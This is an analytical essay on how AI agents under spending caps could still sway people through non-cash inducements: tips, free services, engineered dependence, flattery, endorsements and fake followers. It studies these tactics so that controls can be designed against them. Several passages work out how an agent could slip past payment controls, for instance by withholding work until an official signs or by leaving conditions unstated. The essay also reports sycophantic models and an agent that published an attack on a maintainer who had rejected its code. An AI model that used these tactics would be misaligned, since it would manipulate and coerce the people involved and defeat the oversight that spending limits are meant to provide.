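An AI could do this kind of work, and the theory suggests that an agent would do better approaching a willing politician than the reluctant permit official. For a councillor who already wants more building, c and f are close to zero, and a well-drafted speech might be worth having on almost any terms. Whether this counts as an inducement depends on what he would have done otherwise. The help is assistance if it lets him do more of what he was already doing, but an inducement if he puts the offerer's issue ahead of another one because the free work makes that worthwhile.

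Hall and Deardorff offer a theory that fits known patterns, but they don't estimate how much lobbying works this way, and they say that exchange and persuasion also sometimes occur. The closest their article comes to an estimate is a comparison of spending. At the time, interest groups spent over a billion dollars a year on lobbying Congress, more than their political action committees gave to congressional campaigns and spent independently on them combined. Lobbying therefore made up over half of the total, but spending is a poor measure of effect.

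Personal connections are easier to price, because clients pay for them. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who used to work for members of Congress, and looked at what happened to their income when their old boss left. In simplified form, their model is

log R = a + βP + controls

where R is the revenue that a lobbyist generates in a six-month period and P is the number of serving politicians he once worked for. The term a is different for each lobbyist but constant over time, so it absorbs his talent and any other fixed advantage. That leaves β to capture what changes when a connection disappears. Other terms allow for changes in the fortunes of each party and chamber.

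Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. In an earlier version of their paper, they put the loss at about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist and reported that the drop came within six months, lasted, and did not continue an earlier decline. The lobbyists still knew how Congress worked, but their former boss was no longer there. For former staff of House members, the average effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance, though those whose former boss had sat on the powerful Ways and Means Committee lost a good deal.

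Senators do not leave at random, so this is weaker than an experiment, but it is good evidence that clients pay for the connection itself. It is weaker evidence about what the senators do, because clients might be paying for a sympathetic hearing, for inside knowledge of the senator's views, or for access that turns out to be useless. A spending limit could stop an AI from using such a connection even though the senator receives nothing, because the connection took years of shared work to build and the AI would have to hire the lobbyist who has it.

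### Lunches and sales visits

Unlike a spy, a doctor who switches from prescribing one blood pressure drug to a similar one risks very little, so a small benefit might be enough to sway them.

In *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) matched American doctors' prescriptions in 2013 with a public register of what drug companies had given them. The study covered nearly 280,000 doctors and four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. Almost all of the gifts linked to those drugs were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

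Doctors who received a single meal connected with a drug were more likely to prescribe it over alternatives in its class. The odds were 18% higher for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, 52% and 70% higher for two blood pressure drugs, and about twice as high for desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant. Desvenlafaxine made up less than 1% of prescriptions in its class, so it was still rarely chosen even at twice the odds. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at higher rates.

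DeJong and colleagues describe their finding as an association, so it doesn't establish that a $20 lunch changes what a doctor prescribes. Sales representatives choose whom to feed, and they have good reason to pick doctors who already like the drug or see many patients who might need it. Doctors who are curious about a drug may also be keener to attend a lunch about it. Either would produce the same pattern even if the food had no effect.

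Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, come closer to establishing cause and effect. Between 2006 and 2012, 19 teaching hospitals in five US states restricted visits by drug sales representatives. Larkin and colleagues compared prescribing by the hospitals' doctors before and after the change with prescribing by similar doctors who faced no such restriction. This controls for changes that affected both groups, such as a cheap generic coming onto the market.

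The promoted drugs' share of prescriptions, initially about 19%, fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or roughly a twelfth. The clearest changes came at the 11 hospitals that limited gifts and access to the building and enforced both rules. Eight of them had a statistically significant shift, compared with only one of the other hospitals. The hospitals chose when to act, and a hospital that bans sales visits may also be changing its prescribing culture in other ways. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that representatives merely visit doctors who would have prescribed the drug anyway.

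The restrictions removed several influences at once, and Bergersen's case also combined several. A sales visit can bring lunch, free samples, information about the drug and friendly contact, and the study cannot show which of them mattered. Meals are also hard to class as non-monetary, since an AI agent, like a drug company, would have to pay for them.

### How much influence goes unpaid

Only the evidence on espionage gives a share of people swayed without cash, and that share depends heavily on how "unpaid" is defined. Of the spies whose payment is known, 55% received no money, or 38% excluding those caught before delivering. About 10% of spies acted mainly for a benefit other than money, and between a fifth and a third had such a benefit among their motives. That last range is probably the fairest single answer, but it could be too low because Herbig has no separate category for favours,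 useful information or promises.

The evidence from human cases does not strongly support the claim that payment controls miss most influence. It is safer to say that they miss a substantial minority. The lobbying and medical studies don't provide a percentage comparable to the espionage figures, but they show that commercially valuable influence can reach people who never receive a payment.

These figures are weak evidence of how well recruiters would manage without money, because they all come from settings where recruiters could pay. If recruiters couldn't pay, the unpaid share would be different. Some of the 83 spies with mixed motives might have settled for friendship, flattery or a promised job, and recruiters would have tried harder to provide them.

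An intelligence officer can build rapport with only a few people at a time and may need months for each, but a government with a large budget can easily offer cash. An AI agent under a tight spending cap would be in nearly the opposite position, with little cash but more capacity to build rapport, so it would probably rely much more on non-cash benefits than Kuo or Cherkashin did.

People may not respond as readily to inducements from an AI. A favour may create less sense of obligation when the person knows that it took a machine no effort, and researchers have begun to test this in experiments on reciprocity towards machines. An AI also can't draw on years spent working with someone in a senator's office. A CIA officer who hints that he can help with a visa has a government behind him, but an anonymous AI agent may be unable to offer that kind of help.

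An AI could make up for a low success rate by approaching more people. A human recruiter might approach ten people and win over one, while an AI that succeeds with only one in a thousand could win over ten by approaching 10,000. But if even 1% of the 9,990 who refused reported the approach, the authorities would have about 100 reports to work from, none of which would depend on a bank noticing anything.

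## Information, services and favours

An AI that approaches thousands of people needs an inducement that costs little per person, and information is one of the least expensive. An agent that tells a café owner which street is about to lose its parking can give the same tip to the florist next door. Economists call such a good non-rival, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Money is rival, since an agent can spend a given dollar only once.

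Suppose a tip costs F to find and k to send to each of n people, so that the cost per person is F/n + k. If an agent spends $40 of computing on reading every planning notice in the county, then warns 200 businesses at a cent each, the cost per business is

40/200 + 0.01 = $0.21

A café owner who moves in time might keep $5,000 of profit he would otherwise have lost, more than 20,000 times what the tip cost. The tip's value depends on what he had at stake and has little to do with its cost, which depends on how much there was to read.

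Some tips lose their value as they spread. News of a vacant shop on a better street is worth a lot to the first café owner who acts on it and nothing to those who arrive later, and a tip about a share is worth less once other people have traded on it. By contrast, advice on claiming a tax relief stays useful however many people hear it. An agent can therefore give advice of this kind to everybody, but it has to ration tips about things that people compete for. Rationing may strengthen its position, because each recipient knows that the agent could have told a competitor.

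### Building credit with small tips

Information is harder to value than cash. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. If an agent offers the permit official a secret that will save her $3,000 in return for her signature, she can't check the claim until she hears the secret. If the agent tells her first, she has the benefit and can still refuse to sign.

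An agent can overcome this by first giving her small tips that she can check. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is well informed and right 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that it is guessing and right half the time. Each correct tip multiplies the odds that it is well informed by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five correct tips, which may cost the agent about a dollar in total, raise those odds from 1:4 to almost 5:1. She now thinks the next tip has about an 83% chance of being right, up from 58%, so the $3,000 secret is worth about $2,490 to her instead of $1,740.

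However, someone can build a good record without knowing anything. In an old confidence trick, a fraudster writes to 10,000 people about a share, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. He drops the people who got the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. After five rounds, about 312 people have seen him predict correctly five times in a row. This is deception rather than a pure inducement, but an AI that can send messages for almost nothing could do it on a large scale. The official's calculation is sound only if she knows that the agent did not send different tips to other people.

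### When a tip counts as a benefit

Courts have had to decide whether information can be a benefit, particularly in insider trading cases. Insider trading broadly means trading shares on confidential information in breach of a duty. In Dirks v. SEC (1983), the US Supreme Court heard the case of Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst. A former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, had told him that fraud had vastly inflated the company's assets. Dirks investigated and discussed what he found with clients and other investors, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of the shares. The price fell from $26 to under $15 in about two weeks, so anyone who sold at the start avoided a loss of over 40%.

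The Court overturned the regulator's censure of Dirks. It held that someone who receives a tip is liable only if the insider breached a duty by giving it, which depends on whether the insider personally gained from the disclosure. The gain can be something other than money, such as a boost to the insider's reputation that will lead to later earnings, or something the recipient gives in return. Giving the information to a relative or friend who trades on it also counts, because the effect is the same as if the insider had made the trade and given them the profits. Dirks's source had gained nothing and wanted to expose a fraud.

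Salman v. United States (2016) contains an unusually direct comparison of tips with cash. Maher Kara, an investment banker, testified that his brother once called to ask for a favour. Kara offered him money, but his brother asked for information instead, and Kara told him about an upcoming acquisition.

Suppose an agent does a clinical trial manager's bookkeeping for free, and in return she tells it the trial's results before publication. If the agent's user trades on them, a court following Dirks v. SEC could find that she gained personally even though nobody paid her. The ruling would be harder to apply if she told the agent only because she liked it. The Supreme Court's reasoning about gifts assumes a relative or friend who trades, and it is unclear whether software could count as one.

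In United States v. Girard (1979), a former Drug Enforcement Administration agent offered to find out, for $500 a name, whether people in a smuggling scheme were government informants, and a serving agent looked up the names in the agency's computer files. Both men were charged under a law against selling a government record or "thing of value" without authority, and they argued that it covered only tangible property. The appeals court disagreed, noting that other courts had counted amusement, a witness's testimony and a promise to give an employee his job back as things of value.

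American bribery law also uses the phrase "thing of value", so Girard supports treating information as a possible bribe, although that case was about selling government property. Both Dirks and Girard concerned information that somebody had a duty to protect, but the café owner's tip comes from public notices that anyone may read and pass on. An AI that reads public records better than people do can therefore offer valuable information without revealing a secret.

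### Reciprocity and dependence

Each service takes some work, but an AI may be able to do that work using very few resources. Services can also influence people after the work is finished, through reciprocity (the sense of debt that Burkett advises recruiters to create with small favours) and dependence (the fear of losing help they rely on).

Reciprocity makes refusing uncomfortable. If the discomfort of turning down a helper is worth g to a person, the acceptance condition becomes

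m + v + r + g > c + f + H/N

A person can become more dependent on an agent even if the agent offers nothing more. Suppose an agent does a plumber's bookkeeping, which would otherwise cost him $200 a month, and then says it will continue only if he does something whose effort and risk he puts at $2,000. If he looks six months ahead, losing the help would cost him only $1,200, so he refuses. A year later, the agent asks again. By then he has let his accountant go and no longer knows how his records are organised, so setting up a replacement would cost another $1,500. Refusing would now cost him $2,700, so he agrees. This comes close to a threat, especially if the agent had led him to think he could keep the help.

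In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, an early test of reciprocity towards machines, Fogg and Nass (1997) randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. Each person first used a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed, with very useful results for half of them and mediocre results for the rest. They could then help a computer by comparing colours on its screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette matching human perception. Half did this on the same computer as before, and half on a different but identical one.

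Among people who had received useful results, those who then worked for the computer that had helped them did an average of 11.0 comparisons and spent 104 seconds on the task, while those who worked for a different computer did 5.9 and spent 60 seconds. These groups differed only in which machine they worked on, so good mood or gratitude to the researchers cannot easily explain the result. People whose computer had given them poor results made more mistakes when they worked for it again, which Fogg and Nass interpret as retaliation.

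The test statistics in this short report look mislabelled, so the averages are safer to rely on. The favour was also small, since people did only about 44 seconds of extra work for the helpful computer.

In *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?*, Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck (2016) tested something closer to a bribe. Sixty people each played 20 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a small humanoid robot and earned 50 cents for every win. For half of them, the robot visibly changed its hand in certain rounds to lose. Afterwards, the robot asked every player to describe a series of icons to it, a deliberately dull task they could stop at any time.

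Nearly everyone agreed to help, but the people the robot had bribed described only 5.5 icons on average, compared with 10.1 for the others. The bribe was less effective when the robot was blunt. Players described only 3.7 icons for a robot that said "I need your help later" as it deliberately lost a round, compared with 13 for one that spoke directly but played fairly.

The experiment does not show that bribes from machines generally backfire. The robot gave players small amounts of extra winnings, so the experiment tested money, not a service. The experimenters also paid everyone at least $5, the value of ten wins, so many of the extra wins may have added little or nothing to the final payment. The robot broke the rules of the game to let players win, and some were confused or thought it was malfunctioning. Two said they wanted to return the help. Players rated the bribing robot slightly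 higher for likeability, so they seem to have liked it without feeling that they owed it much.

### Why gratitude towards machines is weak

Returning a favour in these two experiments took people a little time, but when it costs them money, they are much less generous to machines than to other people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played games for small sums against either another person or an AI. In one game, the first player could trust the second, who then chose either to take $2.00 and leave the first player nothing or to give them both $1.40. Of the second players, 75% shared the money when a person had trusted them, compared with 34% when an AI had.

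Another game was designed to isolate pure kindness. By the last move, the partner had taken a risk that could only benefit the participant, who could then keep all $2 or split it evenly. Among participants who reached that point, 43% split the money when their partner was a human and 22% did when it was an AI. Those who kept everything felt less guilty when their partner was an AI.

Participants expected AI partners to cooperate about as often as human ones, so distrust does not explain the difference. A wish to beat the machine does not explain it either. In a game where betraying a cooperative partner would have put participants ahead of that partner but earned them less than cooperating would have, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a person, a gap small enough to be chance. People cooperated with the AI when that earned them more money, but took advantage of it when betrayal was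 more profitable.

People tend to be more generous to a machine when a human receives its earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed 160 behavioural studies and found that 132 had told participants nothing about what would happen to the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people, most of whom made repeated choices between a selfish and a more generous division of money. When the partner was a person, 30% of choices were generous. When the partner was a machine, the share was about 24% if a human received its earnings, 13% if the machine kept them, and 9% if nobody received them.

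They also estimated how much weight people put on their partner's earnings. In their model, a person's satisfaction when ahead of the partner is

u = (1 − β − γq) × own earnings + (β + γq) × partner's earnings

where β is the ordinary weight on the partner's earnings, γ is the extra weight that kindness earns, and q is 1 if the partner has been kind and 0 otherwise. For human partners, β was 0.35 and γ was 0.13. A person who was ahead would therefore give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's earnings by £1, and by the same calculation about 92 pence if the partner had been kind. When no human received the machine's earnings, both weights were close to zero, so kindness from the machine bought almost nothing.

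People also seem to believe whatever makes it easiest to keep the money. Among participants who had heard nothing about the machine's earnings, 42% said afterwards that nobody received them. Among outsiders who read the same instructions with no money at stake, only 18% thought so.

These results can be reconciled with those of Fogg and Nass. Their participants gave up seconds of their time, not money, and might have thought that a colour palette matched to human perception would be useful to people. Reciprocity may therefore work better for an agent that serves a human user than for an AI pursuing its own ends, and better for small requests than for large ones. Even then, an official who did not want to return a favour could tell herself that no person behind the agent would be disappointed.

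A similar pattern appears in real work. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people on the same financial incentives performed worse when working with robots than with other people, especially when the team shared its pay. They attribute the difference under team pay to a lack of altruism towards robots and of social pressure from them. Incentives may partly make up for this. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports that both help people overcome this bias when they assume that their partner is a machine.

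An AI that wants a large favour would do badly to rely on gratitude. The permit official, however, signed because the agent's work was worth $3,000 to her, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people turn down a good bargain because a machine offers it. The finding does affect the order of events, because if the agent finishes all the work first, she may keep it and refuse to sign. The agent therefore needs to hold some of the work back until she signs.

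The laboratory experiments used a desktop computer, a small robot and software that chose moves in games. None of these had spent hours sorting out a participant's tax problems, as a current language model could. People may feel more obliged to a system that has given them that kind of help.

### Small payments and unpaid favours

An AI agent could also ask for help without offering anything. Heyman and Ariely argue in *Effort for Payment* (2004) that people treat a request as either social or commercial, and that mentioning money makes it commercial. Someone who would gladly help a neighbour for nothing may see an offer of 50 cents for the same help as poor pay.

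In the most directly relevant experiment, 159 students spent three minutes dragging circles across a computer screen. Some heard nothing about payment, some got 10 cents or $4 in advance, and others got five jelly beans or half a pound of them. Students who got 10 cents did less work than students who got nothing, but five jelly beans did not reduce effort in this way, and a larger amount made no clear difference. In another experiment, students offered 50 cents gave up on an unsolvable puzzle sooner than unpaid students.

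These results are now less secure. Bauer and Ariely (2021), the journal's editor and one of the paper's authors, report in *Expression of Concern* that the original data are missing and that 13 published statistics do not match recalculated values. After recalculation, six results are no longer significant, including the puzzle result about small payments. None of the six comes from the circle-dragging experiment, but Bauer and Ariely say the problems undermine confidence in the data as a whole.

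In *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash Than for Goods*, Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier paper's remaining experiment, a survey about loading a sofa into a van. They asked 2,203 Americans to rate, from 1 to 11, how likely the average person was to help. Each respondent saw only one version of the request.

| Offer | Low value (about $0.50) | Higher value (about $5) |
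|---|---|---|
| Cash | 3.63 | 7.15 |
| Chocolate or candy, no price given | 5.14 | 6.31 |
| Chocolate or candy, price given | 4.75 | 5.86 |

A request that did not mention payment scored 6.15, well above the score for 50 cents in cash. Contrary to the original claim that the size of a gift doesn't matter, larger gifts also raised the score, but by much less than larger sums of cash did.

The small-payment effect disappeared in a second study, in which 999 British respondents could compare offers. They rated every version of the request, and 50 cents scored slightly higher than no payment (5.35 against 5.15). A stranger who gets one message from an agent is more like the Americans, who saw only one offer. Both studies measured predictions about other people, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would do.

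The American results suggest that an AI agent offering a small payment may get less help than one that asks for free. If willingness to help rises in a straight line between 50 cents and $5, a payment does no better than an unpaid request until it reaches about $3.70. A cap below that amount would rule out every payment that works better than asking for free, so an agent under the cap would do better to ask without offering money. It could also offer a little free work, if people respond to that as they do to a gift of chocolate.

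The experiments in Dessi and Rustichini (2011) best fit the explanation that a payment rule signals an activity's purpose. If so, the effect should be weakest where the purpose is already commercial. People use RentAHuman to earn money, so even small bounties there can attract many applicants. The effect is also irrelevant when the request is to commit an offence. An official who faces $3,000 in effort, discomfort and expected penalties will not approve a bad permit as a neighbourly favour. A small cap therefore still matters for requests like that, but it matters much less for requests to introduce a colleague, forward a document or hold a door.

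### Telling an inducement from ordinary help

AI systems also supply useful information and free work to their users every day. If an agent prepares an official's tax return as an inducement, the return looks the same as one it prepared for anyone else. A rule that restricted the output would restrict ordinary assistance, so a rule has to be based on the terms on which the agent provides the help.

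A useful test is whether the help depends on an unrelated act. Let

D = P(help if she does the act) − P(help if she refuses)

where P is a probability. Ordinary help has a D near zero, or it depends on something needed for the task. An agent can't prepare a tax return without receipts, so it is reasonable for the agent to stop if she won't supply them. It doesn't need her signature on a building permit. A high D together with an unrelated act is strong evidence of an inducement.

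An American appeals court relied on a similar distinction in United States v. Newman (2014), an insider trading case. A Dell employee had passed confidential results to an analyst, who had given him career advice and suggested changes to his résumé. The court did not accept this help as a personal benefit, partly because the analyst testified that he would have given the advice anyway, as he routinely did for colleagues in the industry. The Supreme Court later rejected another part of the Newman ruling, on gifts to relatives and friends.

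The court had to take the analyst's word for what he would have done, but an investigator could test an AI agent directly. The investigator could take a saved copy of the agent and its conversation with the official, then replay the next step many times, with the official agreeing in half the runs and refusing in the other half. If the agent finished her tax return in 95 of 100 runs after she agreed and in 40 of 100 after she refused, D would be 0.55. The investigator would need the same model, memory, instructions and tools, which might not exist for an agent running on somebody's own computer. The agent might also behave differently if it recognised the replay as a test.

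The test identifies inducements, whether or not they are wrong. A shopping assistant that gives a discount only to customers who join a mailing list would count as offering an inducement, and so would many loyalty schemes. The permit case is different because the official has a duty to decide the application on its merits.

The test also misses favours with no condition attached. An agent could do the official's paperwork, ask for the permit a month later, and carry on helping her if she refused. D would be zero, even if she signed because she felt grateful or feared losing the help. An investigator could compare how the agent treats different people. If it did thirty hours of free work for the one official who handles its user's application and none for her colleagues, that would look suspicious.

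Leaving the condition out can also make the favour less effective. Sandoval and colleagues cite research suggesting that gifts are a poor way to bribe public servants because the giver's intention is unclear. If the official doesn't realise that the favour calls for something in return, it gives her no reason to sign. If the agent makes the exchange clear enough for her to act on, its messages probably contain evidence of it, but only someone who can read them would find it.

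## Reputation, praise and endorsement

An agent can prepare an official's tax return for free without anyone else knowing, but it can improve the official's reputation only by influencing what other people think. A public endorsement requires an audience that listens to the agent. Manufactured popularity, such as fake followers, reviews or the "stars" that programmers give to software projects, requires accounts that appear to belong to different people. Private praise requires neither, because only the recipient has to hear it.

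### Private praise

An agent can flatter someone with words alone, and the person gains a better opinion of herself. Many AI models do this unprompted. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with and flatter its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which was released as a preprint in October 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026.

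The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also tested the models on statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

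Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-round live chat with a model that either took their side or did not.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did. They were also 10% less willing to make amends, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. Effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined quarrels, where willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

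People liked the flattering models more. They trusted these models 6% to 9% more, depending on the experiment and the kind of trust, and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people sorry rather than flattery making them stubborn. Apart from the letters, the results are people's ratings of their own intentions. But the effects appeared in all three experiments and persisted after Cheng and colleagues controlled for age, personality and attitudes to AI.

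This is evidence that flattery affects people, but nobody offered the participants a compliment in return for doing something. The models changed what people believed about their own quarrels, which is closer to persuasion than to inducement. The best evidence that people value the praise itself is that it made them more willing to use the models again, and that effect was modest.

Praise, unlike cash, also loses most of its value when the giver states the condition for it. If an agent told the permit official that it would call her a wise public servant as soon as she signed, she would know why it was saying so and would value the compliment very little. An agent that wanted to reward her with praise would have to leave the condition unstated, perhaps by being warm on days when she was helpful and cool on other days.

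Flattery could also lower the value another offer needs to have, by reducing c, the effort and moral discomfort in the acceptance condition. Suppose that moral discomfort makes up $800 of the official's $1,000 for c, and that an agent's assurances that she is doing nothing wrong reduce that discomfort by a quarter. The offer then has to be worth more than $2,850 to her instead of $3,050. The size of the reduction is invented, since ratings on a seven-point scale don't convert into dollars, but the experiments do suggest that approval makes people feel less need to put things right. She might also get this reassurance by describing her plan to her own chatbot, without any from the agent that wants the permit.

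In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, flattery changed people's judgement of the quarrel just as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person. The 801 participants read the same AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that another person had written the reply. Those who thought they were reading an AI's advice trusted it less and rated it lower.

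### Public endorsement

To endorse someone usefully, an AI has to control something that other people pay attention to, such as a popular account or a place in a shopping assistant's recommendations. The value of the endorsement to the person who receives it is roughly

E = A × s × p

where A is the number of people who see it, s is the share of them who act because of it, and p is the profit from each one who does. If 10,000 people see an agent recommend a café, one in 200 goes there as a result, and each spends enough to leave $8 of profit, the owner gains $400. An agent with a new account and no followers can offer him almost nothing.

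Unlike tax advice, endorsements lose value as an agent gives out more of them. If an agent calls 200 cafés the best in town, it doesn't steer customers to any particular one. It has to choose only a few, which gives café owners a reason to compete for its favour.

Readers who know that an agent praises nearly everyone should discount its praise. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is an even chance that a plumber is good, then reads an agent's warm review. If the agent praises 90% of good plumbers and 10% of bad ones, that chance rises to 90%. If it instead praises 51% of bad plumbers, the rate at which the models sided with people in the wrong on Reddit, the chance rises only to 64%.

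Real audiences may be less careful. Participants in the sycophancy experiments often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the best-known case of an AI account endorsing something, the AI's involvement seems to have attracted people.

Truth Terminal was an AI bot on the social network X. Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* describes its creator, Andy Ayrey, as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. The investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot a $50,000 grant in Bitcoin. According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*, the bot also suggested to him that it might one day launch a token that people could buy only if they had interacted with it enough. Users promptly began "farming" interactions with the bot in the hope of qualifying.

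On 10 October 2024, an outsider launched the token that made the account famous, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency token based on a joke) called GOAT. The token's creator tagged the bot, and the bot endorsed it. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put the token's market value at just under $300 million the following week.

Early buyers of GOAT had a good reason to promote it, because new buyers pushed up the price. Those who sold after the rise made a profit that came from later buyers, not from Truth Terminal, so a spending limit on the bot would have made no difference. People also sent GOAT to the bot's public wallet, which came to hold more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency. GOAT's $300 million market value is a poor guide to what promoters earned, because it is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and the price would have collapsed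 if everyone had tried to sell.

ForkLog (2024) reported that the bot was semi-autonomous, and that a human approved its posts and decided whom it interacted with. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* says that the AI wrote the posts and its operator, Ayrey, approved them, and its author guesses that Ayrey steered the bot towards Andreessen. Ayrey also had a financial interest, since he owned about 0.3% of the tokens, which would be worth roughly $900,000 on paper at a market value of $300 million. He said that the bot had not made the token and that the account was not a crypto project.

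An AI therefore wrote the endorsement, and a person who stood to gain from it could have stopped it. The case shows that an endorsement by an AI account can help make many people richer, and give them a reason to spread the account's message, without the account paying any of them. It does not show an AI recruiting promoters for a purpose of its own.

It is doubtful how far this would carry over to a café or a plumber. Blockworks notes that buyers could justify choosing GOAT over millions of other memecoins because AI agents had supposedly spent months creating it. The account also had 113,000 followers, and hundreds of people had been pressing their own tokens on it for months. A memecoin's value comes mostly from attention, so an endorsement that brings attention can itself make the token more valuable, but it can't improve a plumber's work.

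### Manufactured popularity

An agent with no audience of its own can still offer people the appearance of popularity. It could give a café 300 five-star ratings or add thousands of stars to a programmer's project. Readers do not need to trust the agent, or even know it exists, because they trust what looks like the approval of many strangers.

To supply followers itself, an agent needs accounts, and platforms verify users to try to prevent anyone from opening accounts in bulk. The agent can also hire people to follow the recipient. Some of the RentAHuman bounties that Mehta and Deshkumar collected were for this kind of help, including one for following an Instagram page. A payment control could catch an agent that hires followers but would miss one that runs the accounts itself. In either case, a platform can delete the accounts overnight, and the recipient may have to explain why her following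 has disappeared.

Unlike private praise and most favours, this kind of benefit is directly targeted by a rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said in 2023 that it had reason to believe the sale and misuse of fake indicators of influence was prevalent. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024, prohibits selling or buying fake consumer reviews, and buying reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. It restricts reviews by company insiders who hide their connection and covers some ways of suppressing bad reviews. It also prohibits selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots or hijacked accounts.

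Different sections of the rule bind different parties. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews Testimonials* (2024), the bans on suppressing reviews and on passing off a company's own review site as independent apply to "a business", while the ban on fake indicators applies to "anyone". The text of that ban in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024), covers people who "sell or distribute" fake indicators and those who "purchase or procure" them. It therefore applies to both sides of a deal, and the words "distribute" and "procure" suggest that it can apply when no money changes hands.

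Suppose an agent offers the permit official 5,000 bot followers for the page where she sells her logos, and she accepts them knowing they are bots. Whoever runs the agent has probably distributed fake indicators under the FTC's rule, and she has probably procured them, although a lawyer might argue that merely accepting a gift is not procuring it.

The ban covers only people who knew or should have known that the indicators were fake. Among them, a supplier breaks the rule if people can use the indicators to materially misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose, but a buyer breaks it only if the indicators actually misrepresent the buyer's influence for such a purpose. The rule would not apply to the official if she wanted followers for her holiday photographs.

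The knowledge limit is harder to apply to an AI agent. Software can't pay a penalty, so "anyone" has to mean the person or company behind it, who may never have told the agent to distribute fake followers. *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators* (2024), by the law firm BCLP, reports that the FTC is concerned with intentional distribution, not with a business that hires an influencer without knowing that some of the influencer's followers are fake. An operator whose agent distributed fake followers without being told to could try a similar defence, but it would be much weaker if the agent had been doing so for months and the operator had never checked.

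The rule largely does not cover endorsements made openly. A false review by an agent posing as a plumber's satisfied customer is the sort of thing the FTC set out to stop. But if a company's shopping assistant recommends the plumber under the company's own name, there may be no fake customer or follower involved. In its published answers about the rule, the FTC says that only one section covers endorsements by businesses and other entities, and that section concerns companies that falsely present reviews they control as independent.

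### Attacks on reputation

An agent that can publish praise can attack someone just as easily. Such attacks are threats or punishments rather than inducements, but two cases from 2026 show how people responded when AI agents tried to get their way by influencing what others thought, or seemed to think.

The first involved matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) quotes the comment in which the agent told Shambaugh to "judge the code, not the coder" and linked to the post.

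In his posts under that title, Shambaugh explains that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners, to help them learn. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where somebody had linked directly to its blog. This is an informal count by the person under attack, but it suggests that many readers did not discount what the agent wrote, although it openly presented itself as an AI.

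The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said they had supervised the agent very little. Shambaugh considers it 75% likely that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a person was pretending to be an AI. As evidence that people do pretend to be AIs, he cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

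The attack came after Shambaugh had refused the code, so it gave him a reason to change his mind only if accepting the code would have repaired the damage. It could have more influence on the next maintainer, who now knows that a refusal may lead to an attack. In the acceptance condition, that fear would make refusal harder, as the discomfort of turning down a helper does.

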